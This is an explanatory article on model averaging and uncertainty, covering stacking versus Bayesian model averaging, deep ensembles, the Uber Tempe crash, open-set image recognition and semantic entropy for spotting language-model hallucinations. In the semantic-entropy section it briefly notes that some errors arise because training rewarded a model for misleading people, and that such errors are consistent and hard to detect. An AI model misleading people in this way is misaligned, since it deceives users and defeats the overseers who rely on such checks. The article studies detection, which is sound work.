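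Stacking is weaker when data are scarce, because the leave-one-out scores are noisy and the weights that maximise them can be unstable. Yao and colleagues found that the scores were poor estimates with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide gave an example in which stacking still overfits at 50 observations. The true curve is flat at zero. About half the points are scattered around it, and the rest lie exactly on it at a single spot. The candidates are 30 polynomial models of increasing complexity, all of which wrongly assume that the noise is the same everywhere. BMA put nearly all its weight on models near the complex end and fitted a badly wrong curve. Stacking also overfitted, but less severely. SafeBayes, which reduces the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power below 1, stayed close to the flat line. Stacking needed about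 80 points to match it, and BMA about 120.

Grünwald and de Heide kept only the runs in which stacking's own diagnostic showed no problem, and acknowledge that this selection may have biased the comparison. Their explanation is still useful. A complex model can get a good log score by averaging many bad curves whose combined spread happens to match the uneven noise, but the average curve may predict the outcome poorly. Yao and colleagues reply that stacking works with any scoring rule, so the analyst should choose one that suits how people will use the predictions.

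### Is there a Bayesian reason to stack?

BMA follows from the rules of probability if one of the candidate models is true. Stacking needs a different justification, which Merlise Clyde and Edwin Iversen supplied in 2013 by treating the choice of weights as a decision. The best weights are those with the highest expected score on the next observation. Computing that expected score requires the true distribution, which is unknown, so they replaced the expected score with the average score on left-out observations.

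Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, proved that the gap between the two quantities shrinks to zero as data accumulate, under technical conditions and for three common error measures. They claim the result only for M-complete problems, in Clarke's broad sense, which covers many problems that Yao and colleagues call M-open. If there is no true model, there is no distribution under which to define the convergence. However, the expected loss in their theorems is an average over a weighted mix of the listed models, so the guarantee depends on the list.

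Kenichiro McAlinn, Knut Are Aastveit and Mike West, in another comment, ask whether stacking is really Bayesian. They prefer Bayesian predictive synthesis, which treats each model's forecast as a piece of evidence, much as a manager might treat reports from several advisers. The analyst specifies how the outcome relates to the forecasts. In symbols, the prediction is

$$p(y)=\int \alpha(y\mid z_1,\dots,z_K)\prod_{k=1}^{K}h_k(z_k)\,dz_1\cdots dz_K.$$

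Here $h_k$ is model $k$'s forecast distribution, $z_k$ is a value drawn from it, and $\alpha$ is the distribution of the outcome given all the drawn values. If $\alpha$ picks one of the $z_k$ at random with fixed probabilities, the result is an ordinary weighted mixture. But $\alpha$ can also shift the values, so if every model has been 2 units too low in the past, the analyst can learn to add 2. $\alpha$ can also allow for models that tend to be wrong together. McAlinn and colleagues report better economic forecasts with this approach than with BMA and other weighting schemes. Yao and colleagues agree that it is more flexible than stacking, but point out that stacking weights are easier to compute for complicated models.

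Fixed weights are also limited because a model may be better for some inputs and worse for others. Yao and other colleagues later developed *Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking*, in which the weights vary with the input. The method keeps these weights stable by partially pooling them, so data from other groups helps set the weights for groups of inputs with little data. The prediction for each input is still a mixture of the listed models.

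### Enlarging the model

Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, wrote in the blog post *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)* (2018) that the problem of averaging several fitted models had bothered him for over 20 years, and that traditional BMA "doesn't work". He and his co-authors don't consider stacking ideal either. Where possible, they would build a larger model that contains all the candidates as special cases.

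In the eight-model example, the analyst can easily do this by letting the mean be any number and estimating it, instead of using eight fixed means. The true mean, 3.4, is then among the candidates, and with 50 observations the estimate will typically be within about 0.14 of it. This larger model beats every possible weighting of the original eight.

In harder problems, it may not be clear how to join the models, and fitting the combined model can be slow. A mixture model is one simple way to join them, and it estimates the weights and parameters at the same time. In a simulation with three candidates and at most 50 observations, Yao and colleagues found that the mixture model took about 30 times longer than stacking and predicted worse. Tianjian Zhou, another commenter, recommends nonparametric models, which can approximate almost any distribution. These are also hard to compute and may perform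 badly with little data. A larger model still excludes some possibilities. For example, a bell curve with a free mean includes N(3.4, 1), but not a distribution with two humps.

### Giving the catch-all a likelihood

Wenmackers and Romeijn represent the catch-all with a symbol. The eight-model example shows what happens when an analyst gives it a vague likelihood instead.

Suppose we model "none of these" as a uniform distribution from 0 to 10, which has density 0.1. Its average log density is −2.30 per observation, compared with −1.50 for N(3, 1). With a difference of 0.80 nats per observation, the odds against it after 50 observations are typically more than $10^{17}$ to 1. Its posterior probability is then practically zero, even though "none of these" is true. Adding the uniform distribution to the stack as a ninth component would not help, because its best weight is zero.

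A vague alternative, such as a flat catch-all, can expose a large error in the candidates but not a modest one. If the values were around 42, a catch-all covering everything from 0 to 100 would beat all eight candidates after a single observation. But when the truth is N(3.4, 1), only a specific new model would predict the data better than N(3, 1) does.

### Weights that look the same when everything is wrong

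Clyde tested stacking by keeping the eight candidates and moving the truth to N(42, 1). BMA gives all its weight to N(8, 1), and stacking can do no better. The weight of 1.00 does not show that the predictions of N(8, 1) are 34 standard deviations too low.

Marco Ferreira proposed comparing the BMA and stacking weights. If a model has a posterior probability near 1 but a stacking weight well below 1, it is probably the best on the list but misses something important. The check works in the original example, where the truth lies between the candidates, because N(3, 1) gets about 100% from BMA and only 62% from stacking. In Clyde's example, the truth lies beyond all the candidates and both methods give N(8, 1) 100%, so the comparison reveals no problem.

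Unlike the weights, the scores show how badly a model fits. If N(8, 1) were true, its average log score would be about −1.42 per observation. With the truth at 42, it is about −579. Comparing the two numbers is enough to reject the model, but this comparison is a model-adequacy check and not part of stacking. Meng Li similarly argues in another comment that weighting methods, including BMA and stacking, are no use for judging whether a model is good enough in absolute terms.

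Stacking also can't give an event a probability outside the range of its components' probabilities. If every component gives an event zero, the mixture gives it zero whatever the weights. Suppose three diagnostic programs all lack an entry for a new disease. Stacking will reveal the gap only if the past cases include a patient with that disease, because the log score is then minus infinity for every choice of weights. Otherwise, the weights will look ordinary.

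This dependence on past cases limits what stacking can do for oversight. The analyst must know the outcomes of those cases, and new cases must resemble them. If the mix of inputs changes, Yao and colleagues explain how to adjust by giving more weight to past cases that are like the expected future ones. But people who want a confidence figure because they can't check an AI system's answers may have no known outcomes to use in setting each model's weight.

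### Neural networks that share a bias

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Its prediction is usually the average of their predictions. Engineers treat disagreement among the networks as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model could reduce. The remaining randomness in the outcomes is aleatoric uncertainty, or noise.

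Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that this measure is incomplete because it leaves out bias, the errors that the networks share. Disagreement measures how far the networks are from their own average, not how far that average is from the truth.

They illustrate this with a synthetic problem that has one input, $x$, between 0 and 1:

$$y=\sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\text{noise},\qquad \text{noise variance}=x^4.$$

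Between 0 and 0.4 the curve goes through more than seven full waves, with very little noise. Above 0.4 the curve is smooth, but the noise grows. A good measure should therefore show high epistemic uncertainty below 0.4, where the curve is hard to learn, and high noise above it.

Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble in which each network predicted both the average outcome and the size of the noise. On the left, the networks failed to follow the waves because of regularisation, a standard technique that discourages complicated curves. All the networks had this tendency, so they made similar errors and the epistemic uncertainty stayed low. The estimated noise was far too high, because a network fits its noise estimate to the gaps between its predictions and the data. When its average prediction is wrong, the estimate includes the squared error as well as the true variance.

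The total uncertainty in such a case may be about right, since the inflated noise estimate widens the predicted range. But model error is counted as noise. An engineer who sees high noise and low epistemic uncertainty will conclude that the error can't be reduced, even though a better model would remove most of it. Different stacking weights would not help much, because every network misses the same waves.

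The ensemble also understated how much the networks' predictions would vary with different training data. Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh datasets and trained 10 networks on each. The predictions varied more across these networks than within an ordinary ensemble of 10 trained on one dataset. The researchers found similar problems with other popular methods and on a real dataset. They recommend treating epistemic uncertainty estimates as lower bounds and testing for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

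### Stacking with language models

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, stacked statistical models written by a language model. They gave Qwen2.5 Coder 32B a description of a problem and had it write 250 small statistical programs, then discarded duplicates and programs that didn't run. The tasks were to predict the yearly losses of US counties from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. Each task had 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. The stacking objective penalized moving too far from the BMA weights.

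| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Test score, BMA | Test score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

BMA put essentially all its weight on one program each time, while stacking spread the weight over two or three. For hurricanes, stacking gave no noticeable weight to the program BMA chose. Yet the two methods' test log scores were almost identical. Spreading the weight more evenly did not improve predictions on these small tests, though it looks more cautious.

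The flood score also looks very poor in absolute terms. If it is the sum over the ten counties, a flat distribution from zero to $10 billion would have scored about −92, far better than −370. If it is an average, the programs did even worse. Neither the BMA weights nor the stacking weights show this. Bhide and colleagues note that the result still depends on the quality and diversity of the programs the language model writes.

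In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined the forecasts of 70 forecasters, each a language model with a particular prompt and set of information. The forecasters answered questions about future events from the ForecastBench benchmark. The researchers sorted them into 16 comparison groups, some of them overlapping, by the questions they had answered, and learned the weights for each combination from separate past questions. Their method is closely related to stacking, but the weights don't have to add up to one.

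In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest single forecaster. In all 16, the best pair's average squared gap between forecast and outcome was within 5% of the strongest forecaster's. Adding more models did not consistently help. One likely reason is that language models tend to make the same errors, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) report.

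Peng and colleagues also tested a rule that adds up weighted log odds. Unlike a standard stack, this rule can produce a forecast outside the range of the forecasts it combines. With a weight of 1 on each, two forecasts of 70% combine to about 84%, which is reasonable if the forecasters have independent evidence but overconfident if they share it. Every question in the benchmark resolves to yes or no, so the true answer is always among the candidates. The gains therefore show that learned weights can improve forecasts when the possible outcomes are known, but not how the method would do when no model has proposed the right answer.

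## Image recognition: objects that belong to no known class

On March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her a pedestrian.

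The software labeled each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal based on its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new.

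| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
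| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would cross it. Each time her label changed, the software had only one position to work from, which is not enough to calculate speed or direction. When a label lasted, the software used the goal assigned to that label and predicted that she would move along a lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the vehicle's path.

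The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could have used the woman's observed movement to predict that she would cross, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian. Uber should have expected people to cross there, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its test drivers told investigators that they occasionally saw people crossing between junctions.

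The list had both the right label and a catch-all, so the crash is not a simple case of a missing class. The software did not account for people crossing at that spot. The catch-all didn't help, because Uber's engineers had set the software to treat unknown objects as stationary.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from her 2.6 seconds before impact. It could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding the software's ordinary braking limits. By the time the software registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 22 metres away, too close to stop within those limits.

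Several other failures had nothing to do with recognition. Uber had programmed the software to hold off braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software still did not brake hard, because the design allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the crash entirely. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The human operator spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

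Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran the revised software on the sensor data from the crash. The software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation doesn't show how much the tracking fix alone would have helped.

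### Why confidence can rise as images get stranger

Most image classifiers have no "other" label, so softmax divides the full 100% among the known classes even when an image belongs to none of them. A low top share would reveal such an image if the classifier split the shares evenly, but it may not.

In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) discuss classifiers that compare an image with the average of each known class. For an image far from all the averages, softmax can give the nearest class a probability near 1.

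Suppose a classifier uses a single measurement, on which cats average 0 and dogs average 2. Each class's raw score is minus half the squared distance from its average. For an image that measures $x$, the log odds of "dog" against "cat" are

$$\tfrac12x^2-\tfrac12(x-2)^2=2x-2.$$

A typical dog measures 2 and gets a probability of 88% for "dog". An image that measures 10 is unlike any cat or dog in the training data, yet it gets more than 99.99999% for "dog". Its raw scores are very low, at −50 for "cat" and −32 for "dog", but softmax uses only the difference between them, which is 18.

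Deep neural networks are more complicated but can fail in a similar way. Researchers have generated "fooling" images that people can't recognise but networks assign to a class with near certainty. Rejecting images whose highest class probability is below some threshold does not catch these.

Training the network on an extra "other" class helps with the kinds of object included in that class's examples, but nobody can collect examples of every other kind. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) quotes the line "each negative example is negative in its own way," an adaptation of Tolstoy's remark about unhappy families.

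### Open-space risk

Scheirer and colleagues set out to limit how far a label can spread from the examples that support it. They call the region far from any known example of a class "open space". The open-space risk of a classifier $f$ is the fraction of the region it labels as the class that lies in open space:

$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_{O}f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S}f(x)\,dx}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 if the classifier accepts $x$ as a member of the class and 0 otherwise, $O$ is the open space, and $S$ is a large region containing both $O$ and the known examples.

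Suppose a classifier separates dogs from frogs and birds with one measurement. The known dogs fill the range from 4 to 6, and the frogs and birds all fall below 2. A standard method puts the boundary halfway between, at 3, and labels everything above it "dog", including a raccoon that measures 50. If measurements can go up to 103, the "dog" region is 100 units long. Only 3 of those units are within half a unit of a known dog, so the open-space risk, the share of the region that is not close to any known dog, is 97%.

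Adding an upper boundary at 7 shrinks the "dog" region to 4 units, of which 1 is open space, and the risk falls to 25%. Scheirer and colleagues built a classifier with a second boundary like this, on the far side of the known examples. It minimises the open-space risk plus a weighted measure of the errors on the training data. The errors are included because a classifier can bring its open-space risk to zero by accepting only near-copies of its examples.

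The formula measures volume, not how often unknown objects turn up. Scheirer and colleagues had to use volume because nobody knows where unknown objects will fall. The measure also doesn't protect against unknown objects that resemble known ones. A wolf, for example, may lie so close to the known dogs that it isn't in open space.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, applied the same idea to neural networks. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax step of a network that someone has already trained. It works as follows:

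1. For each known class, take the training images that the network classified correctly. Each image has a raw score for every class, so a network with 1,000 classes produces a list of 1,000 numbers. Average these lists to get the typical pattern of scores for the class.
2. Measure how far each of those images is from the typical pattern, and keep the 20 largest distances. Fit a Weibull distribution to them, which is a standard curve for modelling extreme values. The curve turns the distance of any new image into a probability that it is an outlier for that class.
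3. For a new image, take the ten classes with the highest scores. Reduce each score in proportion to the outlier probability for that class, with smaller reductions for lower-ranked classes.
4. Add up everything removed in step 3 and make it the score of a new class, "unknown". Apply softmax to all 1,001 scores. Reject the image if "unknown" comes top, or if the top probability is below a threshold.

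In symbols, if $v_i$ is the raw score of class $i$, $F_i(d_i)$ the outlier probability at distance $d_i$, and $r_i$ the factor that depends on rank, then

$$\hat v_i=v_i\,\bigl(1-r_iF_i(d_i)\bigr),\qquad \hat v_{\text{unknown}}=\sum_i v_i\,r_iF_i(d_i).$$

(The algorithm as printed in the paper has one minus the outlier probability in place of $F_i$, which would penalise typical images instead of outliers. The surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

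Here is an invented example with three classes, for an image that scores highly as a hammerhead shark but has an unusual overall pattern.

| Class | Raw score | Softmax | Fraction removed | New score | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammerhead shark | 8 | 95% | 0.6 | 3.2 | 4% |
| Great white shark | 5 | 5% | 0.3 | 3.5 | 5% |
| Baseball | 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Unknown | | | | 6.3 | 90% |

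Using the whole pattern of scores makes fooling images detectable. A real photo of a hammerhead also raises the scores of other sharks and of whales. A fooling image usually raises the score of its target class without matching the rest of the pattern, so it ends up far from the average.

The method calculates the catch-all's probability from the distances of real images, so nobody has to invent a likelihood for "something else". But someone still has to choose settings such as the number of extreme distances, the number of classes to adjust and the rejection threshold. Bendale and Boult recommend choosing these with a sample of unknown images, but acknowledge that no experiment can tune a threshold for every possible unknown.

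OpenMax was tested on AlexNet, an early deep network trained to recognise 1,000 classes, which labelled about 57% of ordinary test images correctly. The test had 50,000 images from those classes, 15,000 from 360 other classes and 15,000 artificial images designed to fool a network. OpenMax got 9,847 more images right than the plain network, and 3,450 more than softmax with the best threshold. The plain network could not reject any image, so it was wrong on all 30,000 that belonged to no known class. OpenMax's net gain equals about a third of that number, but half of those 30,000 were fooling images, which OpenMax handles particularly well.

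Bendale and Boult found that OpenMax is unlikely to reject an unknown class that is only a slight variant of a known one, such as a different type of shark, because its pattern of scores is too similar to the known class's average. This is the same weakness as with the wolf, and it is a problem because a person checking the output is also more likely to miss one type of shark labeled as another than a rock labeled as a shark.

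### Learning the new classes

In open-world recognition, which Bendale and Boult defined in their earlier paper, people label the images that the system rejects as unknown, and the system adds the new classes to its list. It then resumes checking for unknown classes with the longer list.

Their own version gives each class a score that falls steadily with distance from the class average and reaches zero at a fixed distance. If an image scores zero for every class, the system treats it as unknown. Once people have labelled enough images of a new class, the system adds the class by computing the average of those images. This is fast because the system doesn't have to relearn how to measure distance, which took 15 hours with 50 classes and 22 hours with 200.

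In the largest test, the system started with 200 classes, added 300 more, and then classified images from those 500 classes and from 500 unknown classes. Bendale and Boult report an improvement of almost 74% over a similar classifier that could not reject images. The comparison somewhat favors the new system, because the older one was bound to get every image from an unknown class wrong.

The labels came with the dataset, so the experiment did not measure the work of labeling images by hand. Each class had at least 660 training images, so adding 300 classes with all their images would take at least 198,000 labels. Fewer might be enough to estimate an average, but the paper doesn't report how many.

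The labellers also have to sort the images that the detector rejects. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) notes that methods for detecting novelty do not distinguish one unknown class from another. A single batch might contain three new species, faulty images from a broken camera and many ordinary birds in bad light. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) therefore treats choosing which images to label as a separate task.

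False alarms can take up most of the labellers' time. Suppose a wildlife camera takes 10,000 photos a day, and 100 of them show unknown species. A detector that catches 80% of the unknowns and wrongly rejects 10% of the rest will send labellers 80 photos of unknown species and 990 of known ones. The 20 unknowns it misses get the name of a known species, and nobody looks at them. A stricter threshold catches more unknowns but also sends labellers more false alarms.

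### Do better classifiers reject unknowns better?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, questioned whether detecting images of unknown classes requires special methods. Across small standard benchmarks, classifiers that named known classes more accurately also separated known from unknown images better. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC, which measured this separation, was 0.95.

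Researchers improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied versions of the training images and other standard techniques. On TinyImageNet, where the network learned 20 classes and 180 others served as unknowns, its AUROC rose from 0.577 to 0.827. ARPL + CS, one of the best specialised methods, had scored 0.782 and reached 0.825 with the improved training. Much of the advantage previously credited to specialised methods may therefore have come from better training.

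Vaze and colleagues also replaced the largest softmax share with the largest raw score as the measure of familiarity. Unlike the softmax shares, the raw score keeps some information about how well the image fits any class. The switch raised the AUROC only slightly on TinyImageNet, to 0.830, but raised it from 0.901 to 0.936 on another benchmark, CIFAR10.

The correlation is weaker in larger tests. On ImageNet, with 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown classes, it was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were very different. Within the ResNet family of networks, it was at least 0.99. One type of network, the vision transformer, departed from the trend, but its early training had included some of the supposedly unknown classes.

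Despite the strong correlation, even the best classifiers may not be good enough at detecting unknown objects. On the harder ImageNet test, a network that classified 78.8% of images from known classes correctly had an AUROC of 0.728. This means that if one picks a known and an unknown image at random, the network gives the unknown one a higher familiarity score about 27% of the time.

Vaze and colleagues' explanation also has a gap. They argue that a more accurate classifier should be better calibrated, and that a well-calibrated classifier will have low confidence on images of unknown classes. But the mathematical result behind this argument concerns data like the training data, which contain no unknown classes. *MetaMax* (2022), which builds on OpenMax, notes that ordinary calibration methods assume a closed set and cites evidence that they do poorly on unknown classes.

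Vaze and colleagues did improve how researchers measure difficulty. Scheirer and colleagues had proposed a figure called openness, which depends only on the numbers of classes:

$$\text{openness}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times\text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes}+\text{target classes}}}.$$

With 1,000 known classes, increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 raises openness from 18% to 59%. Yet Vaze and colleagues found that this increase lowered the AUROC by only about 0.006, while choosing unknown classes that resembled the known ones lowered it by 0.05 to 0.06. The number of unknown classes matters much less than how closely they resemble the known ones, so a test whose unknown classes are easy to distinguish from the known ones can make a detector look far safer than it is.

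### Vision-language models still need a list

Vision-language models such as CLIP seem to avoid the problem of a fixed list of classes, because the user can change the list at any time without retraining the model. These models learn from huge numbers of captioned images to represent pictures and text in the same numerical space. To classify an image, the user supplies a list of names, and the model picks the name whose representation is most similar to the image's.

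However, the list is still finite. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested six such classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet images, running each image twice. The first run used all 1,000 class names, and the second left out the correct one, so any name the model chose was wrong.

With the full list, accuracy ranged from 62% for CLIP to 79% for LanguageBind. Miller and colleagues then looked for a confidence threshold that would separate these correct answers from the errors made when the right name was missing from the list. When the threshold was low enough to keep 95% of the correct answers, about half of the accepted answers were wrong. Raising it until 95% of accepted answers were correct meant rejecting at least 88% of the correct ones.

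The proportion of accepted answers that are wrong depends on the test's mix of images. Every image appeared once without its name among the candidates, and unlisted objects may be rarer in ordinary use. The share of errors that get past the threshold doesn't depend on the mix, and the published figures imply that it was between 53% and 69%, even with each model's best confidence measure. Some of those errors were probably near misses, because ImageNet includes many similar classes. For example, an image of one breed of dog may have received the name of another.

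Raw scores had helped Vaze and colleagues, but they did not help here. For all five classifiers that allowed the comparison, softmax shares separated correct answers from errors better than the raw similarity between image and name. CLIP's AUROC was 0.797 with softmax and 0.722 with raw similarity. Raw similarity keeps information that softmax discards, but it is apparently not comparable enough across images to be useful alone.

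Miller and colleagues also tried adding catch-all labels. Some were random strings such as "braxl", which should match no real object especially well. The system rejected any image that was closest to one of these labels.

| Model | Random words added | Accuracy when the right name is listed | Wrong names accepted when it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0 | 62.1% | 50,000 |
| CLIP | 2,500 | 57.3% | 35,092 |
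| ImageBind | 0 | 76.8% | 50,000 |
| ImageBind | 2,500 | 68.4% | 22,872 |
| LanguageBind | 0 | 78.5% | 50,000 |
| LanguageBind | 2,500 | 69.1% | 21,230 |

The random words more than halved the errors of ImageBind and LanguageBind, but both models also chose random words for thousands of images that they had previously named correctly. For some models, the random words mostly removed errors that already had low confidence. CLIP made fewer errors with 2,500 random words, but the share of correct answers it could keep at 95% precision fell from 3.4% to 1.6%.

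Miller and colleagues added real names related to the ImageNet classes to the model's list, and both accuracy and the ability to separate known from unlisted objects got worse. Each new name can cover an object that was missing, but the model can also choose it for images of objects already on the list. Adding every noun in the dictionary is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

Object detectors, which locate objects in a picture as well as naming them, did even worse. Most of the seven that Miller and colleagues tested had a built-in "background" option for anything not on the list. But the detectors still produced between about 113,000 and 1.5 million wrong detections on 4,952 photos, many with low confidence. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections, at most about one in five accepted detections was correct.

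The finding that better classifiers reject unknowns better held only partly in these results. More accurate vision-language classifiers had better overall scores for rejecting unlisted objects, but not at every threshold. ImageBind was much more accurate than ALIGN, yet when the softmax confidence threshold was set for 95% precision, it kept only 5.0% of its correct answers, compared with ALIGN's 8.3%. Among the detectors there was no clear correlation, and ViLD, the best at finding listed objects, was the worst at rejecting unlisted ones.

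More recent work chooses the extra labels more carefully. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input, to add names for possible outlier classes. In one test, the known classes were 101 kinds of food, the list had twelve outlier names for each, and the unknown images showed nature, places and textures. The method did better than an earlier one, EOE, with both models tested. Landscapes look very little like food, so this test is much easier than telling a listed dish from a similar unlisted one.

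Even a complete list would not be enough if the model couldn't recognise the objects on it. In *What Remains OOD?* (October 2026), Luo, Yang and colleagues tested 37 vision-language models on 560 concepts, using a full set of 30,752 images and a harder subset of 14,285. All 37 models did worse on the harder images. Later models were not necessarily better, and models with higher overall scores did not always improve in every category. The study measured whether models recognise a concept, not whether they reject objects missing from a list, so it remains unclear how much newer models have improved on the rejection rates that Miller and colleagues found.

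## Semantic entropy: when every sampled answer is the same mistake

Image classifiers choose from a list of labels, but a language model's candidates are usually answers sampled for the same question. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. It is zero when they all mean the same thing, whether they are right or wrong.

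### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Computing entropy directly over text overstates a model's uncertainty, because it treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy of the three strings is 0.94 nats. Since the first two strings mean the same thing, there are only two meanings, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and their entropy is 0.33 nats.

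Semantic entropy therefore takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model checks whether one answer, read together with the question, implies another, and then checks the reverse. Two answers go in the same group only if each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

The probability of a group can come from the model's own token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also tested a simpler version, which uses the share of the answers that fall in each group. If ten answers split 5, 3 and 2, then

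$$H=-(0.5\ln 0.5+0.3\ln 0.3+0.2\ln 0.2)=0.347+0.361+0.322=1.03\text{ nats}.$$

With ten sampled answers, semantic entropy ranges from 0, when all ten have the same meaning, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten have different meanings. It is 0 even when the shared meaning is wrong.

The grouping step can also go wrong. In one case, a model sometimes answered that a television service launched in 1998 and sometimes that it launched on 1 October 1998. The software put these compatible answers in separate groups, so the entropy was high.

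The method worked well on the models of its time. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per trivia question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. When the model was wrong, the ten answers had 3.89 different meanings on average, compared with 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83. Farquhar and colleagues later tested six open models on five sets of questions, with subjects including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Unlike many rival methods, it requires no training on examples of right and wrong answers.

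### Errors that don't vary

Farquhar and colleagues claimed to detect only arbitrary errors, meaning wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may sometimes name the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one. They explicitly excluded errors that a model repeats because its training data contained a misconception, because its reasoning fails systematically, or because training rewarded it for misleading people.

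They did argue that arbitrary errors are a large part of the total. Their evidence was that a classifier trained on the models' internal states had an AUROC of only 0.687, even though such a classifier can in principle catch other kinds of error. But a simple classifier may do badly for many reasons, and the mix of errors varies between models.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how many of a model's errors were consistent and how many varied across samples. They took the model's most likely answer to each question and drew 15 more at random. If the answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they counted it as a consistent error. Across nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

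Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four models and two datasets. One was a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers train a probe on answers already marked right or wrong.

| Detector | AUROC on varying errors | AUROC on consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
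| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy was almost guaranteed to collapse, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agree. If every consistent error has zero entropy and 80% of right answers do too, the AUROC is 0.40, counting ties as half. A score below 0.5 means that wrong answers look more certain than right ones. The other rows are better evidence that these errors are hard to detect, since the selection didn't force token probabilities or probes to do worse.

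Common misconceptions are an obvious source of consistent errors. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed around them, each with right and wrong answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.60 on it for four models, including 0.58 for Qwen2-7B, while probes reached 0.80 to 0.94.

The comparison probably favours the probes, because a probe scores each supplied answer, whereas semantic entropy, in its standard form, scores the question. Semantic entropy therefore has the same value for the right and wrong answers to a question, which would keep its AUROC near 0.5 even for arbitrary errors. Cho and colleagues also found that reading activations helped only with misconceptions. On three more ordinary datasets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as their activation-based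 method.

### When the model knows the answer

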